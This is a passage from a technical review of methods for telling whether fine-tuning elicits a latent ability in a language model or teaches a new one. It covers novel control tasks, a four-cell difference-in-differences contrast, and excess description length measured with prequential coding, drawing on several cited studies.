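Repeated sampling also cannot establish that a task is new to the model. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, 50 samples have about a 92% chance of including it, but if it does so only 0.5% of the time, the chance falls to about 22%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will soon produce both answers, so finding the right one among the samples is uninformative. The evaluator has to check instead whether the model's average score across many items is above 50%.

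The evidence that a task is novel should come mainly from how the evaluator made it. Testing the model before fine-tuning can reveal a mistake, but it cannot replace generating the task at random.

### Matching the target task

A novel task is a useful comparison only if it is roughly as hard as the target task. The evaluator can match several features directly, including output length. A worked solution of 2,000 tokens gives the model far more to learn from than a one-word label, so 50 solutions provide much more training than 50 labels.

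Answer length can also distort scores. Marques and colleagues score each possible answer by its probability. Without a correction, "2" would get credit whenever the model was about to write "20". They include the line break that ends the answer in the calculation, so the score is the probability of the complete answer, and short and long answers can be compared fairly.

The novel task should have the same prompt layout and answer format as the target task. If the target task is multiple choice, the novel task should be too, with the same number of options. A model that has to learn to answer with a single letter will then benefit equally from learning this in both tasks.

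The number of rules is harder to match. Marques and colleagues' conditional rule has two branches, and Ghosh and colleagues' grammar has about 20 rules. Nobody has a comparable count for competition mathematics. The evaluator can list the steps that recur in a sample of solutions, but two people would probably produce different lists.

Label entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are before the model reads the question. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

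$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A yes-or-no task with equally common answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of the answers are "no", the entropy is 0.47 bits. The novel task should have about the same number of possible answers as the original task, in about the same proportions.

The highest attainable score also matters. A generated task has no mistakes in its answer key, but real tests often do. If 5% of the answers in a target test are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95%, and a criterion of 98% would be out of reach for reasons unrelated to learning. One way to put both tasks on the same scale is

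$$s'=\frac{s-c}{m-c}$$

where $s$ is the score, $c$ is the score from guessing and $m$ is the highest attainable score. On a four-option test with a maximum of 95%, a score of 60% is halfway from guessing to the maximum. On a yes-or-no task with a perfect answer key, the halfway point is 75%.

Two tasks can match on all of these features and still differ in difficulty, partly because difficulty depends on the model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*. Across three datasets and seven models, they fine-tuned with LoRA, compressed each adapter, and looked for the smallest version that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out data.

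The adapter for tagging financial reports took the least space in six of the models, but in Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics adapter took less. The mathematics adapter needed 0.41 bits per adapter value in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative specialized in mathematics. So a dataset that requires a small change in one model can require a larger one in another. The size of the change doesn't measure how many examples a model needs, but because the ranking of tasks differs between models, it is doubtful that two tasks matched on one model would also match on another.

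A more basic obstacle is that matching the tasks exactly requires knowing how many examples the target model would need for the target task if it had no latent ability. The novel task is meant to estimate that number, so an evaluator who already knew it would not need the novel task.

Nonsense words can also make the new task a poor match for the target task. Lampinen and colleagues made theirs short and easy to pronounce in English to limit tokenizer problems, but acknowledge that the words may still interfere with the model's performance. In a preliminary test, the model did worse on the dataset of invented people when nonsense words replaced the names, even with the whole dataset in its prompt. If nonsense words lower performance in this way, an evaluator who uses them would underestimate the model's general learning speed and might mistake an ordinary gain on the target task for a latent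 ability.

Familiar words solve the spelling problem, but their meanings can affect how quickly the model learns. If the hidden order puts "giant" below "ant", the model may learn that pair more slowly than one with no obvious relation. Averaging the results over several random orders should remove most of this effect.

Using several novel tasks of different difficulty helps compensate for imperfect matching. At least one should be clearly easier than the target task, with fewer rules and a low information floor. If the model needs many more examples to learn even that task than the target, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why it learned the target so quickly. If the number of examples it needs for the target falls in the middle of the range for the novel tasks, the evidence for a latent ability is weak.

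### Familiar and unfamiliar facts in one model

Some researchers have compared familiar and unfamiliar items within a single dataset. All the items have the same format and the same model learns them, so neither the model's size nor its general learning speed can explain why it learns some items faster than others.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalog of signs of disease. The model had to give the code for each term, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Each term appeared with five different prompts in every epoch. The model gave the correct code for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 epochs.

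The researchers had also asked the original model for each code 50 times, with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term. The model learned these terms after an average of 2.9 epochs and the others after 11.4, or roughly 15 exposures compared with 57. The real difference is probably larger, because the model still hadn't learned about 30% of the other terms when training stopped.

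Stronger traces sped up learning more. The model learned the code after an average of 1.0 epoch when at least 10% of the sampled answers were right, and after 3.4 epochs when the share was above zero but below 10%.

Some of this could be because common terms are easier, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also fitted a model that accounts for how often each term and code appears in papers, and how many diseases experts have linked to the term. Latent knowledge still had a hazard ratio of 2.6. If two terms were equally common and the language model had not yet learned either, it was about 2.6 times as likely to learn the one with latent knowledge in the next epoch. The full table gives 2.72, with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 3.73. The ratio changed during training, so this is an average.

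The study calls latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking is uncertain. The number of linked diseases had a hazard ratio of 2.42 per standard deviation, so a term two standard deviations above average would have a larger advantage than one with latent knowledge (hazard ratio 2.6). Well-documented terms probably appeared more often in pretraining, and 50 samples may have missed weak knowledge of some of them. The real effect of prior knowledge could then be larger than 2.6.

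A second experiment comes closer to pure elicitation. The researchers trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalog for genes and proteins, and held out another 400. A code such as GO:0005739 for the mitochondrion is nearly arbitrary, so learning other codes should not help the model recall it. The model initially got 379 of the held-out codes wrong. During training, it gave the correct code for 22 of these, or 5.8%, at least once.

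Most of the improvement was among the roughly 40 held-out terms for which the model had latent knowledge. The hazard ratio was 13.67, with a wide 95% interval (4.39 to 42.59) because there were so few successes. The training data did not contain these codes, so the model must have already known something about them or guessed well.

Training also damaged existing knowledge. The model knew 43 Gene Ontology codes at the start and got 24 of them wrong at some point, and the damage was much greater for codes outside the training set. This is a good reason to start every novel task from a fresh copy of the target model. If the evaluator taught a copy the novel task and then used it for the target task, the novel-task training might already have disrupted the latent ability.

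Gekhman and colleagues found the same difference in speed in an older experiment. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 6,142 questions and varied how many were about facts the model didn't know, while keeping the mix of question types the same. The score on validation questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model had learned most of the known facts in the training set but only a small share of the unknown ones. It learned the rest within 50 epochs.

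Even fine-tuning only on unknown facts could help a model recall facts it already knew. At its best epoch, a model trained this way correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions on the best-known facts. But it correctly answered only 6.5% of questions that the original model got right only when its answers were randomly sampled, and no choice of training data raised that figure above 17.2%. Fine-tuning on some facts does little to help a model recall others that it only weakly knows, so a failure to improve on held-out facts is poor evidence that the model has no knowledge of them.

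Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on facts, as did Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi. Both studies are good evidence that prior knowledge speeds up fine-tuning even without any difference in model size. Neither shows how large the effect would be for a skill such as programming, where a model can learn one part of the task long before another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi point out that their method depends on a clear moment when the model first gets an item right, which a skill of several steps does not have.

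## Combining both controls in one estimate

When an evaluator uses only a control model, the ratio of the two models' example counts on the target task estimates the product $KG$, where $K$ reflects the target model's knowledge of the task and $G$ reflects every other difference between the models. On a novel task, neither model has specific prior knowledge, so $K$ is 1 and the ratio estimates $G$ alone. Dividing the target-task ratio by the novel-task ratio should then leave $K$.

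The experiment has four cells, because the evaluator fine-tunes both models on both tasks, each time from a fresh copy. If $n(M,T)$ is the number of examples that model $M$ needs to reach criterion on task $T$, the contrast is

$$R=\frac{n(\text{control},\text{target})\,/\,n(\text{target model},\text{target})}{n(\text{control},\text{novel})\,/\,n(\text{target model},\text{novel})}$$

Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions:

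$$\log R=\big[\log n(\text{control},\text{target})-\log n(\text{target model},\text{target})\big]-\big[\log n(\text{control},\text{novel})-\log n(\text{target model},\text{novel})\big]$$

Econometricians call this kind of comparison a difference-in-differences. The formula illustrates how the two controls could fit together and is not an established measure. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how well a language model memorizes a batch of its training text. They took the change in the model's log-likelihood on that batch after training on it, and subtracted the change on held-out text over the same period.

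*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a similar, earlier measure called selectivity, which is a small classifier's accuracy on a linguistic task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels. Marques and colleagues make a similar comparison in models of roughly 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They compare a rule that builds on ordinary arithmetic with one that doesn't, each against its own control. Both differences come from the same model, though, so they don't measure whether one model learns faster than another.

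### Two invented cases

These example counts are made up:

| | Target task | Novel task |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Case A:** target model | 10 | 400 |
| Control model | 300 | 1,200 |
| Target model's advantage | 30-fold | 3-fold |
| **Case B:** target model | 10 | 100 |
| Control model | 100 | 1,000 |
| Target model's advantage | 10-fold | 10-fold |

In Case A, the contrast is 30 divided by 3, or 10. The target model's faster general learning accounts for only a threefold advantage. In Case B, the contrast is 1, so general learning speed explains the target model's whole advantage over the control. Results from the target task alone would show a large advantage in both cases.

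The contrast is the same if the evaluator compares tasks first and models second. In Case A, the target model learns the target task 40 times faster than the novel one, and the control learns it 4 times faster. If the target task is four times easier for any model, that factor appears in both models' results and cancels. The novel task therefore doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the target task, which is an advantage over testing the target model alone.

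### What cancels and what remains

A simple model of learning makes the assumptions explicit:

$$n(M,T)=\frac{d_T\,s_M}{h_{M,T}}$$

Here $d_T$ is the difficulty of the task, $s_M$ is the general slowness of the model, and $h_{M,T}$ is the model's head start from specific prior knowledge. A model without such knowledge has a head start of 1, and a head start of 10 means that it needs a tenth as many examples. Substituting this into the contrast cancels difficulty and slowness:

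$$R=\frac{h_{\text{target model},\,\text{target}}}{h_{\text{control},\,\text{target}}}\times\frac{h_{\text{control},\,\text{novel}}}{h_{\text{target model},\,\text{novel}}}$$

If the novel task is new to both models, the second fraction is 1, and the contrast measures how much larger the target model's head start is than the control's. The contrast equals the target model's head start only if the control has none.

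A contrast of 1 is therefore poor evidence that the target model lacks the ability. The numbers in Case B are what we would expect if the target task were ten times easier than the novel one and neither model had a latent ability. They fit equally well if the tasks are equally hard and both models have a latent ability that gives them a tenfold head start. More examples or seeds would not distinguish these explanations, because the expected counts are the same under both. The evaluator needs a different control model, such as a filtered twin, or independent evidence about the relative difficulty of the tasks.

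If the control model already partly knows the target task, the contrast will be too small, just as the ratio on the target task alone would be. When it is unclear how much the control knows, it is reasonable to treat the contrast as a lower bound on the target model's head start, as long as the control's pretraining did not hinder it on the target task.

The novel task can cause a similar error. If the target model can already do modular addition and the control cannot, the target model has a head start on that task too, and the contrast is again too small. If both can already do it equally well, their prior ability cancels out of the contrast.

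### When the size advantage differs between tasks

The weakest part of this model is probably the assumption that $s_M$ is the same on every task. Larger models may have a bigger advantage on some tasks than on others, even when no latent ability is involved.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, provide some of the data needed to check this. They pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on two translation tasks and one summarization task. Their results fit the formula

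$$\hat{L}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. They measured $\hat{L}$ as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Setting $\hat{L}$ equal for a small and a large model gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{small}}}{D_{\text{large}}}=\left(\frac{N_{\text{large}}}{N_{\text{small}}}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

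This somewhat supports using ratios, because under the formula the larger model's advantage is the same factor at every target score. Zhang and colleagues also tried a formula that adds the effects of size and data instead of multiplying them. That formula, under which the advantage would depend on the target score, predicted held-out results slightly worse on average.

The size of the factor varies a great deal between tasks, however. These figures follow from their exponents for full fine-tuning:

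| Task | $\alpha/\beta$ | Advantage of a model twice as large | Advantage of a model ten times as large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English–German translation | 3.5 | 11-fold | 2,900-fold |
| English–Chinese translation | 2.4 | 5-fold | 270-fold |
| Summarization | 2.8 | 7-fold | 570-fold |

If an evaluator used English–German as the target task and English–Chinese as the novel one, the contrast would be about 2 for models that differ twofold in size and about 11 for models that differ tenfold. The contrast of 11 would arise entirely because size affects these two ordinary translation tasks differently, but it is larger than the contrast in Case A and would look like strong evidence of a latent ability.

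These numbers are rough. The exponents come from at least 100,000 examples per task, so they may not apply to a few dozen examples. The two translation tasks also used separately pretrained models, and how well those models already handled each language may have affected the exponents. And because $\beta$ is small, rounding it to two digits changes the tenfold advantages considerably.

With LoRA on English–Chinese, $\beta$ was only 0.025, which implies that doubling the model's size helps as much as using more than 5,000 times as much data. The ratio is this large mainly because the extra data helped so little. Ratios of example counts become unstable where the learning curve is nearly flat, so the criterion should lie on a steep part of the curve.

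Still, the translation results are a good reason to choose a control model close in size to the target, because any mismatch between the tasks' exponents matters less when the size gap is small. A target task more complex than the novel one could also produce a contrast above 1 by itself, since only the larger models in the pretraining experiments by Huang and colleagues learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

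The evaluator can test for this problem by calculating the contrast for two novel tasks, using one as a stand-in for the target. Neither model has a head start on either task, so the result should be close to 1. If it is 6, a contrast of 10 on the real target is only weak evidence of a head start. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes similar checks that economists use. They look for differences in trend before a treatment began, and calculate how large a violation of their assumptions would overturn the result.

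### Mismatches that do not cancel

A difference in difficulty cancels only if it multiplies both models' example counts by the same factor, but an information floor adds to both counts. If no model can learn the novel task from fewer than 500 examples, and the target model needs 600 while the control needs 800, the ratio is only about 1.3, even though the control needs three times as many examples above the floor (300 versus 100). If the target model had a 30-fold advantage on the target task, dividing by the novel-task ratio would then give a contrast of 22.5 instead of 10. Subtracting the floor would fix this invented case, but the exact floor is rarely known, so it is safer to choose novel tasks with a low one.

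The novel task must also require the same kind of learning as the task being studied. A random lookup table tests only memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this criticism of control tasks with random labels. Lesci and colleagues found stronger and more persistent memorization in larger models. If size helps more with memorizing than with learning rules, a random lookup table will make a larger target model's general advantage look too large and could hide a latent ability.

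### The scale of measurement

A simpler experiment trains every cell on the same number of examples and compares the gains in score. Its result can depend on how the evaluator expresses those gains. Suppose the target model rises from 50% to 90% on the target task and from 20% to 60% on the novel task, while the control does not improve on either. Both rises are 40 percentage points, so the difference-in-differences is zero. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, they are

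$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}\approx 2.20
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 1.79$$

The target model now appears to have gained more on the target task. Both scales are valid, but the results suggest a latent ability only on this one.

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when the choice of scale makes no difference. Essentially, treatment must be as good as random for one part of the population, and the untreated outcomes of the rest must have a stable distribution over time. A comparison of two particular models on two particular tasks has no obvious equivalent to either condition, so the scale is likely to matter. For outcomes between 0 and 1, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds by default and reporting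 results on at least two scales if the right one is uncertain.

Counting the examples a model needs to reach a criterion such as 80% avoids part of the problem, because the model crosses 80% at the same point whether the evaluator plots percentages or log-odds. It also avoids comparing models at an arbitrary training-set size, which can affect how they rank. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of encoding images of handwritten digits before training a classifier on them. One encoding had the lowest loss of the three after 60 examples and the highest after 31,936.

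But comparisons of example counts also depend on the scale. In Case A, the target model needs 290 fewer examples than the control on the target task and 800 fewer on the novel task. Its advantage on the target task is therefore smaller when measured by subtraction, but larger when measured by ratio. The argument for ratios assumes that a faster learner needs a fixed fraction of the examples. The formula from Zhang and colleagues supports this within a task, though the fraction differs between tasks.

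Some results don't depend on the scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a suitable rescaling can remove an interaction between two factors unless their lines on a graph cross. The lines would cross if the target model needed 10 examples on the target task and the control needed 300, but the target model needed 1,200 on the novel task and the control needed 400. No rescaling that preserves the order of the counts could make the target model the faster learner on both tasks. This pattern would be much better evidence of specific prior knowledge than Case A, where the target model learns faster on both.

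The contrast can also depend on the criterion, since learning curves may have different shapes. Reporting the contrast at several criteria, such as halfway and 80% of the way from chance to the highest attainable score, would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

### Counting the examples fairly

Labeled examples used to choose the training settings also provide information. If an evaluator tunes the learning rate on 1,000 validation problems and then trains on 10, the model needed more than 10 labels to succeed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) measured performance with 3 to 100 examples and chose all models and settings under the same data limit. An evaluator could do the same, or at least give all four cells the same validation budget.

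The spacing between training-set sizes limits precision. If an evaluator tries 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, a model that needs 110 is recorded as needing 300. Errors of up to threefold in each cell can combine into an almost ninefold error in the contrast, which would make the result of Case A nearly useless. Whitney and colleagues start with a coarse set of sizes and then search repeatedly within the interval where the model first reaches criterion. Their search assumes that more data never makes performance worse, which the mathematics results from Luo and colleagues contradict.

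### Seeds, tasks and confidence intervals

After several runs in each cell, the evaluator can average the logarithms of the counts and calculate a standard error for each average. If the four cells are independent, the standard error of the contrast is

$$SE(\log R)=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2+SE_3^2+SE_4^2}$$

If each cell has a standard error of 0.2 (about 20% of the count), the combined standard error is 0.4. The approximate 95% interval runs from $R/e^{1.96\times0.4}$ to $R\times e^{1.96\times0.4}$, which is 4.6 to 22 for Case A and 0.46 to 2.2 for Case B.

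Training both models on the same samples can narrow the interval, because a lucky sample tends to help both. Medical researchers face the same situation when they compare two risk ratios that share a control group. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* gives the variance of the difference between the two log risk ratios as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the two models' log counts have a correlation of 0.5 on each task, the interval for Case A shrinks to between 5.7 and 17.

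Extra seeds make the estimate more precise for one novel task, but they don't show whether another task would have given a different answer. To find that out, the evaluator needs several novel tasks and should base the interval on the spread of their results.

Suppose the target model's advantage over the control on five novel tasks is 2, 2.5, 3, 3.6 and 4.5. The geometric mean is 3, as in Case A. If the logarithms of these ratios are roughly normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for one more task of the same kind runs from about 1.2 to 7.8. The 30-fold advantage on the target task is far above this interval, and dividing 30 by the interval's ends gives a contrast of about 4 to 26. An advantage of 7 on the target task would fall within the interval, even though it is more than twice the mean.

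A confidence interval for the average, which would run from 2.0 to 4.4, is too narrow for this comparison because the target is a single task, and single tasks vary more than averages do. The evaluator also cannot treat the five contrasts as independent estimates, because they all use the same two counts from the target task, and an error in either count affects all five.

The number of models also limits the conclusion. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports learning speed in pairs of twin models that share a starting checkpoint. The researchers subtracted each model's starting performance, averaged each pair's results over several targets, and treated the pair as one observation. By this standard, one target model and one control count as a single observation, however many runs they involve. The interval therefore applies only to those two models,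 and another reasonable control might produce a different contrast.

### Models that never reach criterion

A control may not reach the criterion before the training data runs out. In that case, Whitney and colleagues record a lower bound on the number of examples needed. In their experiment with digits, one encoding reached the required loss after 3,395 examples, while another had not reached it after 31,936, so its entry is "> 31936".

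The effect on the contrast depends on which task the control fails to learn. If the control in Case A had not learned the target task after 5,000 examples, the target model's advantage on that task would be more than 500-fold and the contrast would be more than 167. If the control had not learned the novel task after 5,000 examples, the target model's advantage on that task would be more than 12.5-fold and the contrast would be less than 2.4. If it had learned neither, the four counts would set no upper or lower limit on the contrast.

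The bound of 167 is arithmetically correct, but it may be unrelated to latent ability. The control may be too small to reach criterion with any amount of data, like the small models that stopped improving in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A lower criterion that every model can reach gives a more useful ratio, and the evaluator can report the failure at the higher criterion separately.

When only some seeds fail, leaving them out or entering the maximum of 5,000 as their true count would make the control look faster than it is. The median is still usable if more than half of the runs succeed. With three successes and two failures, it is the count for the slowest successful run.

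### Estimating data efficiency cheaply

Fine-tuning two models on one target task and five novel tasks, with five seeds at each of seven training-set sizes, takes 420 runs. Je and Raffel offer a way to predict a task's learning curve without fine-tuning on that task.

They define data efficiency as the area under the learning curve. The horizontal axis is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, up to 5,000. The vertical axis is the score, scaled so that the zero-shot score is 0 and the highest attainable score is 1. The highest attainable score is human performance or the best score they observed, whichever is higher. An area near 1 means the model learns the task from very few examples.

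To predict the area, they find the 10% of examples on which the model is least confident, label 32 of them, and calculate the weight change that each one calls for. The median similarity between pairs of these changes is their predictor. A linear regression fitted to other tasks converts it into a predicted area $a$, and the predicted curve is

$$\hat{f}(x)=x^{(1-a)/a}$$

where $x$ is the position on the logarithmic axis, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The exponent is chosen so that the area under this curve is exactly $a$.

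Across 30 tasks, the predicted area was off by 0.086 on average. Two simpler predictors, the size of the weight changes and the model's confidence, were off by about 0.13. Someone aiming for 70% of the attainable improvement would label 219 unnecessary examples on average by following the prediction, compared with 3,860 by always labeling 5,000.

For the four-cell contrast, though, an error of 0.086 is serious. If the axis starts at one example, a predicted area of 0.70 means the model needs about 160 examples to get 80% of the way to its highest score. It would need about 43 if the true area were 0.786 and about 390 if it were 0.614. The estimate for a single cell could therefore be off by a factor of roughly three, and the contrast combines four such estimates.

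The regression coefficients also differ between models. The slope was 0.545 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.797 for Mistral 7B, so an evaluator would have to fit separate regressions for the target and control models. Repeating the original procedure, with 30 tasks and seven training-set sizes, would take 210 runs per model, or 420 for both. This is worthwhile only for an evaluator who plans to test many tasks on the same two models.

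The method also predicts training-set sizes less accurately on tasks where performance levels off far below the human score. On MMLU and a set of medical entrance questions, for example, the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even after 10,000 examples. A hard target task could easily behave the same way. The predictions are most useful for choosing which training-set sizes to try first. Measuring the contrast itself still requires actual fine-tuning runs.

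## Measuring the gain in bits instead of examples

Counting examples treats a one-letter answer and a 10,000-token reasoning trace as equal. Excess description length (EDL) measures the bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs from its training labels, so it puts both on one scale. Elicitation may take few bits and teaching many, but a low EDL alone is not enough to identify a latent ability. A model that learns quickly in general can also have a low EDL on a task it has never seen, so a control model or a novel task is still needed.

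### Prequential coding

Better predictions allow shorter codes. If a model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, a suitable code can transmit that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. This length is the model's cross-entropy loss on the label, which training software usually reports in nats instead of bits.

Prequential ("predictive sequential") coding applies this to a whole training set. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of the training procedure. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers.

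1. Alice encodes the first answer using the starting model's probabilities and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer, so the copies remain identical.
4. They do the same with the next answer, using the updated model, and continue to the end of the training set.

Bob now has an exact copy of Alice's trained model, although she never sent any weights. The number of bits she sent is the prequential description length:

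$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's weights just before it trains on that example. Further epochs add nothing to the total, because Bob already has the answers and can repeat the training himself.

Researchers can also describe a model and its data with a variational code, which adds a penalty for the complexity of the weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses prequential codes instead, citing Blier and Ollivier's finding that these codes give much tighter estimates and track generalization more closely.

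### From code length to EDL

Part of what Alice sends is information that no amount of training on this data would make predictable. EDL removes that part by subtracting the loss that the final model, $\theta^*$, would still have on $n$ new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Suppose model A has losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1 bits on its four training examples, each measured before it trains on that example, and a final test loss of 1 bit. Its EDL is $7-4=3$ bits. Model B trains on eight examples, with losses of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and also ends with a test loss of 1 bit. Its EDL is $23-8=15$ bits. Both models' losses fell from 4 bits to 1, but model B absorbed five times as much information. The longer training set doesn't explain this difference, since four more examples at a loss of 1 bit would leave model A's EDL at 3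 bits.

A low EDL means little unless the model's loss also falls. A model that starts with a loss of 4 bits and never learns anything has an EDL of zero. A fair comparison uses models that start and finish at about the same loss, as A and B do.

EDL is the area between the training loss curve and the final test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the prequential code in nearly the same way and interprets the area above the final loss as the number of bits needed to describe the final model. Whitney and colleagues earlier proposed subtracting the best loss that any model of the same kind could reach. Evaluators rarely know that loss, but they can calculate EDL from an ordinary training log and a test set.

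The calculation is simple, but the result can be noisy. It multiplies any error in the test loss by $n$, so with 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits shifts the EDL by 10 bits, more than three times model A's total. The order of the examples also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variance or a confidence interval, especially for small datasets.

Batch size has a large effect on the EDL when there are few examples, because a model scores every example in a batch before it updates its weights. If model A had processed its four examples as a single batch, each would have taken 4 bits to encode. Assuming the same final loss, the EDL would have been $16-4=12$ instead of 3, even though the model's prior knowledge was the same.

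### Random labels and random rules

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what EDL measures. In the simplest, the labels are pure noise, drawn at random from 16 options separately for every training and test example. A well-calibrated model needs 4 bits per label both before and after training, so the expected EDL is zero.

The model may still store a lot of information. *How much can language models memorize?* distinguishes the information a model stores about a particular dataset from the information it stores about the process that produced the data. It estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds a similar figure of 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A model could memorize thousands of random labels and still have an EDL of zero, because the memorized labels don't help it predict new ones. EDL can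 be negative if memorization makes the model assign high probability to wrong answers on the test set.

A fixed random rule, by contrast, has a positive EDL. If training and testing use the same lookup table of 128 random answers, each from those 16 options, every entry the model learns saves 4 bits whenever it comes up again. With enough training, the EDL approaches the table's full 512 bits. A random order over 100 tokens is another such rule, and with it the model can use what it learned from some pairs to predict others it has never seen.

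So a task made of random content can have a high EDL, as long as the training and test items depend on the same random draw. Shuffling the labels destroys the rule that links inputs to labels. The shuffled task is useful for checking that the measurement gives zero when it should, but it has no rule for a fast learner to learn faster.

### One example among many rules

A yes-or-no label that singles out one of 1,024 equally likely rules can also add 10 bits to the EDL. If only that rule gives the answer "yes", the model assigns "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so its loss on the label is 10 bits. If the rule then predicts all future answers perfectly, the final loss is zero and all 10 bits count toward the EDL.

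The paper caps the information from one example at the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which would be 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. That cap holds only on average. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, the answer would be "no", which eliminates just one rule. A typical label therefore carries little information, but a lucky or well-chosen one can carry a lot. This matters because people often select small fine-tuning sets by hand, as LIMO did.

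EDL also doesn't count information in the questions, since Bob has those from the start. Questions chosen with the hidden rule in mind can reveal part of it without adding to EDL, just as a list of neighboring pairs would reveal a hidden order.

### The pattern of teaching

Many tasks have several parts that a model must learn separately. Donoway and colleagues represent this with $K$ concepts, each of which lowers the loss by $\Delta$ bits once the model has seen an example of it. If the examples cover the concepts at random, the average EDL per example is approximately

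$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n}\approx\frac{\Delta}{u}\left[1-(1+u)e^{-u}\right],\qquad u=\frac{n}{K}$$

With 100 concepts worth 3 bits each, this gives 0.14 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.90 after 179 and 0.30 after 1,000. At first, the model has seen too few concepts to predict most test items well, so little of what Alice sends has become useful for prediction. The value peaks when the model has seen about 83% of the concepts. After that, most examples repeat concepts it has already seen.

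Donoway and colleagues associate the early rise with teaching. In elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples indicate which existing ability to use and later ones add little.

Format learning can hide this pattern. If a model has to learn both a set phrase and a new ability, it may learn the phrase within a few examples and then make no progress for a while before the ability starts to develop. EDL per example drops during this pause, so an evaluator who stops there will see what looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

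A large gain in a rare ability barely changes the average over a broad test. A rule that saves 10 bits per item on 1% of test items adds only about 0.1 bits per item to the average improvement. An evaluator worried about a narrow but dangerous skill should therefore calculate the EDL on items that require it.

### Experiments that vary prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that elicitation and teaching differ by orders of magnitude in EDL at comparable performance. The paper covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance.

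Donoway and colleagues preview what appear to be the same experiments. They report that EDL per label token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching, and that both patterns held in Llama 3 models of 1B to 8B, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 14B, and a 1B model called TinyStories. If TinyStories was pretrained only on the corpus of simple children's stories that shares its name, it is a good example of a control with different pretraining, since such stories contain little arithmetic.

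In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information it needed for a task that had previously required teaching. Teaching the skill first reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation.

This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers the number of bits a model needs. The pre-taught model had the same size and original pretraining, so neither can explain the change. But the extra training may also have made the model quicker at learning arithmetic of any kind. The researchers could check this by training another copy on an unrelated skill for the same number of steps and measuring both copies on an invented arithmetic rule.

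In another control, they randomly shuffled the labels, and the EDL fell to near zero. EDL therefore does not simply measure how much training a model has received.

They also report that small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. That threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. For an adapter with 10 million trainable parameters, this means 100,000 to a million bits for elicitation and more than 10 million for teaching.

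The teaching threshold could reflect a lack of storage, because it is not far below the measured capacity of 3.6 to 3.95 bits per parameter. The elicitation threshold is much too low for a lack of storage to explain it, unless adapters store far less per parameter than whole models do. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open. Until someone explains the low threshold, an evaluator shouldn't use these thresholds alone to classify a gain.

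### Training very few parameters

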